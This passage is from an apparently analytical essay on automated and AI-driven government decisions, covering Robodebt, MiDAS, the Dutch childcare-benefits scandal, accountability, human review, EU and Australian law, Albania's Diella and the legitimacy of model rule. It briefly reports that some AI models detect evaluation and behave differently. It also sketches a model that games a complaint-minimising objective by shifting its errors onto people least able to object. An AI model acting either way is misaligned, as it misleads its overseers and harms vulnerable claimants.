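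The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. It gives an error rate of 93%, which comes from a state review of roughly 22,000 fraud findings that the computer made alone. Open Minds reports that the fraud finding didn't stand in 92% of appeals. That figure could overstate the error rate, because innocent people are probably more likely to appeal.

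A wider state review in 2017 found mistakes in about 85% of the findings the computer made alone and 44% of those involving staff. Staff involvement may not explain the difference, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Even a 44% error rate is too high to justify accusing people of fraud.

In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the victims could receive compensation, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began. Michigan Public (2022) notes that some of those wrongly accused weren't eligible. If all 40,000 had shared the money equally, each would have received US$500 before legal fees.

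### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the software did learn from data, but it had less power. Parents there receive an allowance towards childcare. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model trained on earlier applications, both correct and incorrect, to score new ones. Officials then manually checked the applications with the highest scores. The model's factors included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority judged this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

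Officials then applied the law so harshly that small mistakes became ruinous debts. If a parent received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of her own share, the authority would demand the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation of the law until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. In some investigations that didn't depend on the risk model, fraud teams stopped payments to every customer of a childminding agency they suspected.

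If the authority had chosen files by lottery but kept the same rules, it would still have ruined families, though a smaller share of them would have been foreign nationals. If it had kept the model but asked parents to repay only the €300, the selection would still have been discriminatory, but no one would have lost her home over a mistake. The model therefore partly determined who suffered, but the harm was so severe mostly because of the law and the officials. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim.

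### Fixed rules and learned policies

Officials designed Robodebt's formula rather than having a model learn it from data, then got the scheme through Cabinet and defended it against critics for years. Much of MiDAS also followed fixed rules that people had written. Both cases are good evidence of what can happen when a government enforces a computer's output automatically, but they don't show whether a learning model would choose better policies than people do.

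Whether a learning system would have noticed Robodebt's mistake depends on which debts it counts as mistakes. Suppose Robodebt sends letters to 100 people who owe nothing. Sixty don't reply, and of the 40 who do, 30 find their payslips and clear themselves. That leaves 70 debts on record that nobody has disproved. A model trained to treat those debts as correct would estimate that 70% of the letters were right, although all 100 were wrong. It might also learn to pursue people who had moved house or were ill, since they are the least likely to reply.

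The model's objective could make this worse. Ministers judged Robodebt by how much money it would save. If a model were set to maximise the amount recovered, a false debt that someone paid would count as much as a real one. Subtracting refunds would improve the objective, but Robodebt's refunds came years after the payments, so a total calculated over only six months would leave them out.

The supporter could also point out that people were responsible for the worst conduct in Robodebt, and that software has no career to protect by misleading an ombudsman. That is true, but people also ended the scheme. Lawyers, tribunal members and claimants succeeded because the government eventually had to accept that the law was against it. A system without people would have nobody who could decide to give up.

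### The case for automation

Officials who decide cases one at a time can be very inconsistent. In the early 2000s, one judge at Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. A fixed program would treat two identical applications the same way, whereas an official might be harsher before lunch or dislike an applicant's accent.

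Automation can also reduce petty corruption by removing the official who demands a share. Muralidharan and his colleagues tested biometric payment cards in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, in areas with 19 million people. Public works wages arrived faster and less money went missing, with no sign that people lost access. Their later study of Jharkhand, another Indian state, found that stricter identity checks reduced corruption but cut off many legitimate claimants. An important difference is that people in Andhra Pradesh could still collect their money without a card. The Andhra Pradesh experiment supports automating payments, but it has little to do with automating decisions about who deserves them.

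During the pandemic in 2020, Togo used a model trained on mobile phone records and satellite images to find poor people in rural areas, and paid them by phone. This method wrongly excluded between 4% and 21% fewer poor people than the government's alternative of choosing whole districts. A complete register of households would have done better, but Togo didn't have one, and compiling it during the pandemic would have been very difficult.

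Togo used its model to hand out money, whereas Robodebt took money back. A wrong payment costs the treasury a little, but a wrong deduction can leave a household unable to pay its rent. Wrongly refusing a payment can be just as serious, so the distinction is imperfect, but it suggests that governments should automate approvals before refusals. Software could approve every straightforward claim within minutes and send the rest to a caseworker.

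Consistency is a weakness when the rule is wrong, because every claimant in the same position gets the same false debt. Robodebt could harm a few hundred people in an afternoon, as many as a careless caseworker might harm in a career. But a uniform mistake is also easier to trace. Once the government admitted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for every debt based on an average, although Murphy noted that this took a huge and expensive programme. If hundreds of caseworkers had each made different mistakes, the government would have struggled to find the victims.

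### Notice, reasons and a hearing

Due process requires a government to follow fair procedures before it takes something from a person. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It said courts should decide how much process is due by weighing how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government.

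In the case of the woman with the false debt of A$6,435, suppose an officer could check her file for A$200 and would always spot a mistake. The check would be worth its cost if more than about 3% of such debts were false. Australian claimants' incomes vary so much that the real share was bound to be far higher. The calculation also leaves out the distress, which for some people was the worst part.

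Notice would have helped her if it had told her plainly, before the debt existed, that the department would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. She would have seen the mistake immediately. The actual letters asked people to confirm an annual total, which gave an honest person no reason to object. In a pilot, 60% of people didn't respond. Many of them had probably never seen or understood the letter, and the department should have tried to reach them in other ways.

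If the agency had given her reasons, she could have challenged the debt afterwards. A table of the earnings assumed for each of the 26 fortnights would have been enough, and the software already had the figures. Giving reasons is harder with a learned model whose scores nobody can interpret. An agency can avoid this problem by using the score only to decide whose file to open, and then proving the debt with payslips or bank records that the person can check.

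A hearing before enforcement would have stopped the department from taking her money during the dispute and made it prove its claim to someone independent. It would also have slowed the scheme. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and officers would have needed 43 years to review them at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. The government could have hired more officers, but many of the debts would have cost more to check than they were worth, so the savings that ministers expected depended partly on not checking them.

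Hearings alone wouldn't have been enough, since the tribunal's rulings against averaging didn't stop it. A ruling that a formula is invalid would have to suspend every debt that relies on the formula until the agency wins an appeal or changes the software. Automation could make the law more effective here, because an agency can stop a program everywhere at once, while retraining thousands of staff might take months.

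The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them about how agencies automate decisions and recover debts. It recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, offer a clear route to review, and publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that another body have the power to audit the systems, and that staff generally not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such harm. A government that wants savings from people who find it hard to fight back could still pass a law that permits income averaging. Those people would receive notice, a full explanation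 and a hearing, but they would lose because the law allowed the method.

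## Who answers for a model's decision

Australia's royal commission into Robodebt called ministers and officials to give evidence, and asked them why the scheme had continued despite legal advice. If a purely model-driven government wrongly stopped a jobseeker's benefit, she might get her money back and a record of the calculation. But no person would have decided to stop the benefit, so it isn't obvious who a commission could call.

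### Explanations, questions and consequences

In an influential 2007 account, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship in which an actor, such as a minister, answers to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, turns this into three conditions (information, debate and judgment) and uses them to rate existing arrangements for overseeing AI.

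Rost rates American regulation of medical devices that use AI as strong on all three. The regulator reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, consults advisory committees, and can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates the use of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program, in sentencing lower because trade secrecy hides how it works and its maker has no set forum in which to justify its errors. These are one author's ratings. In the medical case, the regulator questions and penalises the manufacturer, not the device. If a governing model had no organisation behind it, a regulator would have no one to question or penalise.

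A model could meet part of the information condition better than an official can. The benefit office could store every input and output and rerun the decision exactly, while a caseworker may not remember a file from last month. The reasons for the decision are harder to recover. Pamuk points out in *Beyond Transparency* (2025) that explanations of complex models often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the original. The simpler model may be inaccurate, and the experts who build it decide which features to emphasise. Rost adds that some recent AI models can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently, a problem that even full access to their internal workings doesn't solve.

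Debate requires someone who is accountable for the answers. A parliamentary committee could ask a language model why it moved everyone to scheme C and get a competent reply, then ask for the case against scheme C and get an equally competent one. A minister who defends a policy, however, commits herself to what she has said, and the committee can hold her to it next year. Some questions are also about choices the model didn't make. If the committee asks why the government counts jobs at six months, only whoever chose that measure can give a useful answer.

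Consequences are the weakest part of holding a model accountable, because it has no office, property or liberty to lose. Parliament could retrain or delete it to protect people from further mistakes, but this is closer to repairing a tool than to punishing an official. Any fine would come out of public money.

Designers could try to imitate the fear of consequences by training the model to minimise successful complaints, but the model could then improve its score by shifting its mistakes onto the people least able to object. Suppose it makes 1,000 mistakes a year, half about people who complain successfully 30% of the time and half about people who do so 5% of the time. That produces 175 successful complaints. If all 1,000 mistakes were about the second group, there would be only 50, a drop of more than two-thirds, although the model would have harmed just as many people.

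### Who is to blame

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally blame someone for what a machine does only if they had enough knowledge and control to prevent it. If the machine keeps learning while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either of them, which leaves nobody to blame.

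The gap is often smaller than this suggests. The programmers of the jobseeker model may not have foreseen scheme C, but anyone who thought about it could have seen that counting jobs at six months would reward jobs that last seven months. The person who chose the measure knew enough to be at fault. It is harder to blame anyone if the model moves people onto scheme B and some of them suffer a rare injury that appeared in no earlier record.

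In 1980, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. In the jobseeker case, parliament voted for more employment, a ministry translated this into a six-month count, a contractor trained the model, and the benefit office connected it to the payment system. Each could truthfully say that the others might have prevented the harm.

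Thompson wanted to judge each person by what she did, what she knew, and whether she could have acted differently, rather than blame everyone equally or automatically blame whoever was at the top. An official who learned that scheme C's jobs were ending after seven months and kept the measure anyway is responsible for keeping it, even though many other people helped to build the system. But this approach needs people whose conduct a forum can examine, and there would be fewer of them if the model also chose its own measures and connected itself to the payment system.

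Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this the moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane whose instruments disagreed. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them alone hides how the automation had shaped their skills and situation.

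A caseworker who must approve 200 of the model's decisions in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. She has the legal power to refuse them, but lacks the time and information to judge which ones she should refuse. If she approves a wrong one, the ministry can say that a trained member of staff made the final decision.

### Making the authoriser answer for everything

One reply to all these problems is that whoever authorises a model should answer for everything it does. The law already makes employers pay for many injuries their staff cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This works well for compensation. If the government has to compensate every jobseeker whose benefit the model wrongly stops, jobseekers don't need to find out who made the mistake.

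A minister can fairly be blamed for her own choices about a model, but not for every mistake it makes. Suppose the model makes a million decisions a year and 1% of them are wrong, which is 10,000 mistakes, or about 27 a day. She could not deserve dismissal for each one, but if parliament excused them all, her accountability would mean nothing. The choices she should answer for include the objective, the error rate she accepted, and what she did when things went wrong. If she approved an error rate of 1% and kept the model running for a year after auditors told her the rate was 3%, she is to blame for 20,000 avoidable mistakes.

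Responsibility also weakens over time. If a minister authorises the model in 2027 and it revises its policy every six months, it will have made eight revisions by 2031, probably under ministers who never chose to use it. Parliament could require each new minister to renew the authorisation or switch the model off. If parliament itself authorised the model, voters could punish the majority party at the next election. But elections decide dozens of issues at once, and the people the model harmed may be few.

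The reply fails for a purely model-driven government because it is unfair to make someone answer for a system she can't stop. A minister who can see the complaints, change the objective and suspend the model has enough control to be accountable for it. But she is then on the loop, since the model runs only as long as she chooses not to intervene. A minister who signed the original authorisation and has no further power could answer for signing it recklessly, but not for each decision that followed.

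### Whether human review works

Many governments try to keep people responsible by requiring a human to check the model's output. Ben Green, who researches government algorithms, examined 41 such policies in a 2022 article. He argued that they rely on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes, which people mostly can't do, according to the evidence. The policies can therefore make a flawed algorithm look safe while shifting responsibility from the agency that bought it to the staff who use it.

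Later experiments support his concern. In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job applicants of different races with comparable CVs. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants picked each group equally often. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

In 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles, often with an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to give some wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who consulted the assistant accepted about 93% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback helped them reject more of the wrong ones, but they still accepted many.

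Puzzles are not benefit claims, and a trained caseworker might do better or, late on a busy afternoon, worse. But these rates show why the value of review depends on how accurate the model already is. Suppose reviewers accept 93% of right decisions and 80% of wrong ones, and that whenever they overturn a decision, they turn a right one into a wrong one or the reverse. For every 1,000 decisions, this gives:

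| Wrong before review | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 67 | 107 |
| 260 | 208 | 52 | 260 |
| 850 | 680 | 11 | 691 |

If the model is wrong 5% of the time, review more than doubles the number of mistakes. At an error rate of about 26%, review leaves the number unchanged. At 85%, roughly the rate that a state review found in Michigan's computer-only fraud findings, it removes 159 of the 850 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and leaves 691. Reviewers with these habits would do the most good when the model is wrong so often that the agency shouldn't be using it.

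Human judgement can be better than an algorithm's. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk score in some bail cases but not in others. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2025 that the score didn't improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and that the algorithm's decisions alone would have been less accurate. This is a reason to let the judge decide without the score, rather than to have the judge check it.

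Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show why the algorithm is appropriate and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A benefit office could collect this evidence by mixing 500 deliberately wrong decisions into its caseworkers' files. If the caseworkers caught only 100, the office couldn't rely on them as its safeguard. It might do better to give fewer caseworkers more time and have them concentrate on appeals and on decisions to stop someone's income.

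### The explanation a public is owed

Anyone who answers for a model has to explain it to people who aren't statisticians. Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, asks what an explanation lets citizens do, and finds problems with two popular kinds of explanation.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. For example, the office could tell a jobseeker that she would have got a place on scheme B if she had applied for ten jobs a month instead of six. This is useful if she wants B, and the office can give the explanation without revealing how the model works. But she has to take the advice on trust, and the office gains power over how she lives. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents to move house or accept mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. Parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense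 to them. By complying, people also reinforce the patterns that the model has learned, which makes the model harder to reform.

Full transparency gives people information about the model, such as its data, its design and the weight of each factor. Most people can't use this information without help, so transparency gives power to experts, some of whom work for the companies that sell such systems. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials were unusually open about a tool that scores the risk to children reported to the authorities. They published data, paid for outside evaluations and let a researcher observe the staff. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, while other researchers found that racial disparities were smaller only because staff distrusted the tool's recommendations. Pamuk objects that this debate took place mainly among academics, and that officials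 never publicly defended their choices to the families most affected.

Pamuk proposes system-level justification instead. The people who run a system would have to explain what it is for, why it optimises a particular measure, how well developers trained it to do so, and who gains and loses. In the jobseekers' case, the ministry would have to say publicly that only 42% of the minority find work on scheme B, and that it still prefers B because it values the majority's extra jobs more than the minority's lost ones. People could disagree with that without knowing anything about the model's code.

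Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that predicted British school-leavers' grades in 2020, after the pandemic forced the government to cancel A-level exams. The algorithm was a fixed formula rather than a learning model, and it used each school's past results and its teachers' rankings of pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. Officials explained that they wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the overall spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Pamuk says this explanation let the public connect the unequal results to particular choices. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant lost their jobs.

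Pamuk argues that legal review wouldn't have been enough, because the algorithm was properly authorised and broke no law. She uses Jeremy Waldron's distinction between being judged against settled rules, as in a court, and answering to the people one acts for, who may apply their own standards. British families were making a political judgement when they objected that the results favoured private schools.

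The A-level case was also unusually favourable to public pressure because the grades affected students across the country in the same week, and their parents could vote. Benefit claimants receive their letters one at a time and may never meet. Pamuk accepts that justification works only with an engaged public and effective ways to sanction officials. Justification also needs human operators who chose the system's purpose. A purely model-driven government could publish the 42% figure, but it would have no one who had weighed that figure against the majority's gain and could defend the result.

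### How the law treats automated decisions

Legal systems have to determine whether software may make decisions at all, and whose decisions they are if it does. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. But an EU country can authorise such decisions by law if it protects people's rights and legitimate interests. A parliament that wanted a model to govern could try to use this exception.

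An agency cannot always avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. In one case, a lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, which argued that only the lender had made a decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If an agency's caseworkers approve nearly everything a model recommends, the recommendation could therefore count as the decision.

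In February 2025, the same court considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated check had judged her a poor credit risk. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the process had used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. One acceptable approach might be to show how different data would have changed the result, which is the counterfactual explanation that Pamuk criticises. Such an explanation would help her challenge her score, but it wouldn't show the public whether the scoring system was fair.

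Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated administrative act only if another law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for evaluative judgement. Software could therefore calculate a fee from a fixed table, but it couldn't decide which of several suitable measures a person deserves. Separate provisions in tax and social security law allow full automation when nothing about the case calls for an official's attention. The general rule would exclude most of what makes a governing model attractive, which is its ability to choose between options. A legislature could avoid this restriction by removing the discretion, for example with a law that sends everyone over 50 to scheme B, but it would then have chosen the policy itself.

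In Australia, a court considered whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. The tax office had sent Mr Pintarich a letter offering to settle his tax debt, apparently including interest, for a lump sum of about A$839,000. An officer had entered details into a template without checking the letter the system produced. Mr Pintarich paid, and the office later demanded more interest. In 2018, two of three Federal Court judges ruled against him. They held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it outwardly, and that nobody at the tax office had decided to cancel the interest. The third judge dissented, warning that the law had to adapt as software took over work that people used to do.

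The Pintarich ruling let the government abandon an offer because no person had decided to make it. If courts applied the same test to a purely model-driven government, its letters might never count as decisions, and people challenging them could struggle to show there was anything to review. Australian social security law avoids this by treating a computer's decision as the decision of the head of the department. Claimants then have a decision to appeal, though the department head may not have known about it.

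The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. People must be able to oversee, override and stop these systems, and the law mentions the danger of relying on their output too readily. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into certain regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, Europeans have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law to challenge an automated benefit decision.

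### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes its role as independently assessing each bid for a public contract, to help make tenders "100% free of corruption". Diella began as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, where people have been able to use it since April 2025 to get documents such as marriage certificates.

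The legal documents gave Diella far less power than the announcement did. Two presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". When Diella's avatar appeared in parliament that month, Rama gave it part of his speaking time because a decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. The speech was a pre-recorded video, so members of parliament could not question Diella.

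The available evidence doesn't show that Diella has decided any tender. In WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), Enio Kaso, who helped to design Diella, said it would help to draft contract terms, set the criteria that bidders must meet, and estimate a maximum price from past contracts and from tax and customs data. He said the human who accepted its suggestion would always remain responsible.

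That could turn a procurement officer into a moral crumple zone. Suppose Diella suggests a limit of €8 million for a road that would cost an honest company €10 million to build. The only bidders might be companies that plan to cut corners. The officer who accepted the limit would have to answer for the road, even though she may not have known how the software reached the figure.

A year after the appointment, the Diella project was "still in development" and staff had only just finished writing its technical specifications, according to Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's procurement agency, quoted in ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). In November 2026, Rama announced that a second AI system, Gjoni, would soon join Diella in procurement. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports his promise that anyone with concerns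 would be able to check the process manually.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the majority held that the decrees addressed one person, the prime minister, and so weren't general rules that the court could review in this way. It also found that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute about the powers of state institutions, and it didn't rule on the merits.

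The majority described Diella as a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees hadn't appointed it to the Council of Ministers. In its view, a technological tool can't create, expand, transfer or replace a public power, and responsibility stays with the body or official to whom the law gives that power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wouldn't accept technology as an excuse for avoiding responsibility. The judges also called for a clear legal framework, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated its data.

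Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted to decide the case on its merits and argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. The majority avoided this conflict by treating the title as having no legal effect. On either view, Albania's constitution doesn't seem to allow a purely model-driven government, because a human or a human-run institution has to hold the power.

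That principle still leaves practical gaps. Rama answers to parliament for setting up Diella, and a procurement officer would presumably answer for a tender. But ABC Color reports that the government never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), an Albanian human rights group and a research centre, found that the country's existing instruments gave technical guidance on AI but set out no clear legal duties and no mechanisms for oversight or responsibility. A company that lost a contract because of a faulty estimate could be sent back and forth between the purchasing authority and the agency that runs the software.

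Prosecutors are investigating that agency, AKSHI. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, and more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash is subject to seizure orders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director, among others, but had not indicted anyone by August 2026. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing.

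Even if a court clears everyone, the investigation shows why it isn't enough for the software to have no personal interests. Staff at AKSHI choose the data and instructions that Diella uses. If one of them added examples that favoured a friend's company, Diella could favour that company in every tender while its suggestions looked impartial. Prosecutors can search an official's home and freeze her bank account, but Diella has neither, so it can't take a bribe or pay a fine.

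### When human governments escape blame

Officials often avoid consequences too. The anti-corruption inquiry into Robodebt led to no criminal referrals. After the A-level protests, two senior officials left, but Gavin Williamson, the education secretary who had authorised the algorithm, kept his post for another year. If accountability usually fails, a government might lose little by replacing officials with a model that keeps complete records and corrects its errors quickly.

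The strength of this objection depends on what accountability is for. Bovens gives it three purposes: letting citizens control the people who govern them, preventing abuses of power, and helping governments to learn. A model could serve learning well, since engineers can correct a faulty formula for everyone at once. If learning were the only purpose, a forum that could rewrite the model would have little need to punish anyone.

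Preventing abuse and keeping citizens in control depend on what powerful people expect to happen to them. Some officials will always escape consequences, but the risk of facing them makes others behave better. Parliament can make escape less likely by protecting whistleblowers, keeping better records or giving investigators more independence. These reforms would not deter a model, because it would still have nothing to lose, and they would affect the people around it only if the law still made those people responsible for it.

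Automation can also make the problem worse by giving officials something else to blame. In August 2020, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, although his own government had set its aims. A minister responsible for a governing model would be tempted to say the same. Parliament could make this harder by requiring her to sign the objective and a maximum error rate before the model starts, publish the actual error rate every month, and suspend the model if that rate exceeds the maximum. She might still keep her job after a failure, as Williamson did, but she couldn't plausibly say that nobody had chosen the aim or known about the mistakes.

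## Whether good results could make such rule legitimate

A supporter of purely model-driven government could admit that nobody answers for its decisions, but argue that this matters little if the decisions are good enough. Suppose ministers who choose the schemes themselves get 560,000 of a million jobseekers into work each year, while the model has got 608,000 into work every year for ten years. Auditors have confirmed the figures, and the extra jobs last. Any minister would want an adviser with that record, but it is less clear that the record gives the model a right to send a woman to scheme B and stop her benefit if she stays at home.

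### Legitimacy from results

Danaher divides theories of legitimacy into three kinds. Pure instrumentalists judge a way of making decisions only by its results, such as less crime or greater wellbeing. Pure proceduralists judge the process itself, for example by whether the people affected can understand it and contribute to it. He prefers mixed theories, which consider both results and process.

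For a pure instrumentalist, the model has a better claim to rule than the ministers because 48,000 more people find work. The American philosopher Richard Arneson has defended a theory of this kind, in which even democracy deserves support only if it produces better results than the alternatives. People who lose their jobs because of a worse policy might well agree with him.

Danaher objects that if only results counted, a court could legitimately treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. An instrumentalist, who judges procedures only by their results, could reply that the witnesses' suffering is itself a bad result. Danaher accepts that the line between results and procedures is blurred, and sees this as a reason to prefer a mixed theory, which counts the cruelty whether it is classed as a result or as part of the procedure.

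Instrumentalists also need a standard for comparing results, such as how much a job for someone in a minority counts against a job for someone in the majority. People who disagree about the standard need a fair method for settling it, and they can't choose that method by its results while they disagree about which results are good. To consider the strongest case for rule by model, suppose that everyone already accepts the standard.

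### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a more promising argument, because it starts with the individual instead of total benefit. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally justified if a person acts better on the reasons she already has by following its orders than by relying on her own judgement.

Suppose there are two schemes, and each jobseeker has a 60% chance of finding work on the one that suits her and a 50% chance on the other. She picks the right scheme 55% of the time, while the model picks it 80% of the time. Her chance of finding work is then 55.5% if she chooses and 58% if she follows the model. If she wants a job, she has a reason to follow the model, even if she doesn't understand how it works. Raz thought that an authority's order should replace a person's own weighing of the case. This makes sense here, because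 if she followed the model only when she agreed with it, her chance would still be 55.5%.

On this account, however, authority can vary from person to person. Raz pointed out that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Similarly, a jobseeker whose back injury isn't in any record may choose better than the model. And if the model put everyone on B, members of the disadvantaged minority would have a 42% chance of finding work, compared with 50% on A. Following that order would go against their own interest in finding a job, however many jobs it created for others. The government could reply that members of the minority also have reasons to share burdens fairly, as taxpayers do, but it would then have to show that this burden is fair.

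Raz later added that an authority is justified only where acting correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. Choosing a vaccine dose probably meets this condition, but choosing a husband does not. Choosing a training scheme is somewhere in between, and people who care a great deal about what they do all day could reasonably keep that choice for themselves.

Relying on the model's record is also a problem when people cannot check it for themselves. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines rule by a hypothetical machine far more capable than people, and notes that Raz's argument assumes people can evaluate an authority's performance independently. Jobseekers can count how many of them have found work, but they could not so easily check a claim that closing every coal mine this year would prevent worse unemployment in thirty years.

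### A box that decides better

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues for giving AI power over policy. He imagines a society that finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People enter goals and constraints, and the box produces policies. Rigorous tests show that these policies are significantly better than those of human experts, and nobody has found a major error. However, nobody can work out how the box reaches its answers.

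His case for using it has three premises: that policies should be judged by a society's fundamental moral values, that governments should implement the best policies by that standard, and that AI is better than people at finding and enacting them in certain areas. He doesn't claim the third premise is true yet, and says readers can ignore the paper until it is.

Sætra then considers the objection that people need to take part in politics to live well or to regard their government as legitimate. He replies that most people already have little part in policymaking, because large societies rely on representatives and officials. Under his proposal, everyone would be excluded from the technical work but equally free to debate society's goals. He thinks ordinary people might even find a debate about basic values easier to join. He answers the complaint that machines lack morality by arguing that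 a machine incapable of morality is also incapable of corruption.

Sætra supports his hopes for participation by citing WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped to design an algorithm for a food donation service. It made the service more efficient and improved people's view of its fairness. But deciding which charity receives a box of food involves much less coercion than taxing people or stopping their benefits, so the project's success gives little reason to expect participation to work as well there. Sætra also accepts that technical questions are political, which makes it harder to justify excluding people from them. The AI Economist's tax rates of up to 80% on lower incomes, for example, are obviously political.

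He defends a more limited arrangement than a purely model-driven government. His conclusion depends on people controlling society's direction and fundamental goals, and on mechanisms for control and backup. According to a University of Oslo page about his work, he also thinks people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of it.

### Being right and being in charge

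Such defences have to explain why someone who knows best shouldn't simply rule. The American philosopher David Estlund examined an argument for rule by experts, which Danaher sets out roughly as follows:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, and we should judge procedures by whether they achieve them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what these outcomes are.
3. Procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the power to decide.
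4. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if power belongs to those who know best.

Estlund objects to the move from knowledge to power in step 3. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but this doesn't entitle her to fine the patient for every cigarette. Estlund calls the mistake the expert/boss fallacy. He thinks that anyone who claims a right to coerce people, even if they are right, needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept.

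Results matter in his own theory, where democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than a random choice would. Among the procedures that reasonable people could accept, he prefers the ones that work better.

Danaher adapts the argument to algorithms by replacing the people who know best with a system that predicts best. A supporter of the model could then claim that no reasonable person would reject a system that gets 48,000 more people into work a year. Estlund objects to rule by human experts because reasonable people may suspect hidden biases. If university graduates had extra votes, for example, the social groups with more graduates would gain power, and their biases might cancel out the benefits of their education.

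Ten years of good audited results would weaken this suspicion of the model, although its records could still miss some kinds of harm. Such results would do less to answer the objection about the doctor. If her advice were right every time for ten years, her patients would have an excellent reason to listen to her, but she still wouldn't have the right to fine them for ignoring it.

### Rule that people cannot follow

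Danaher also has an argument of his own, based on what happens to citizens when algorithms take over public decisions:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits people's scope to do either.
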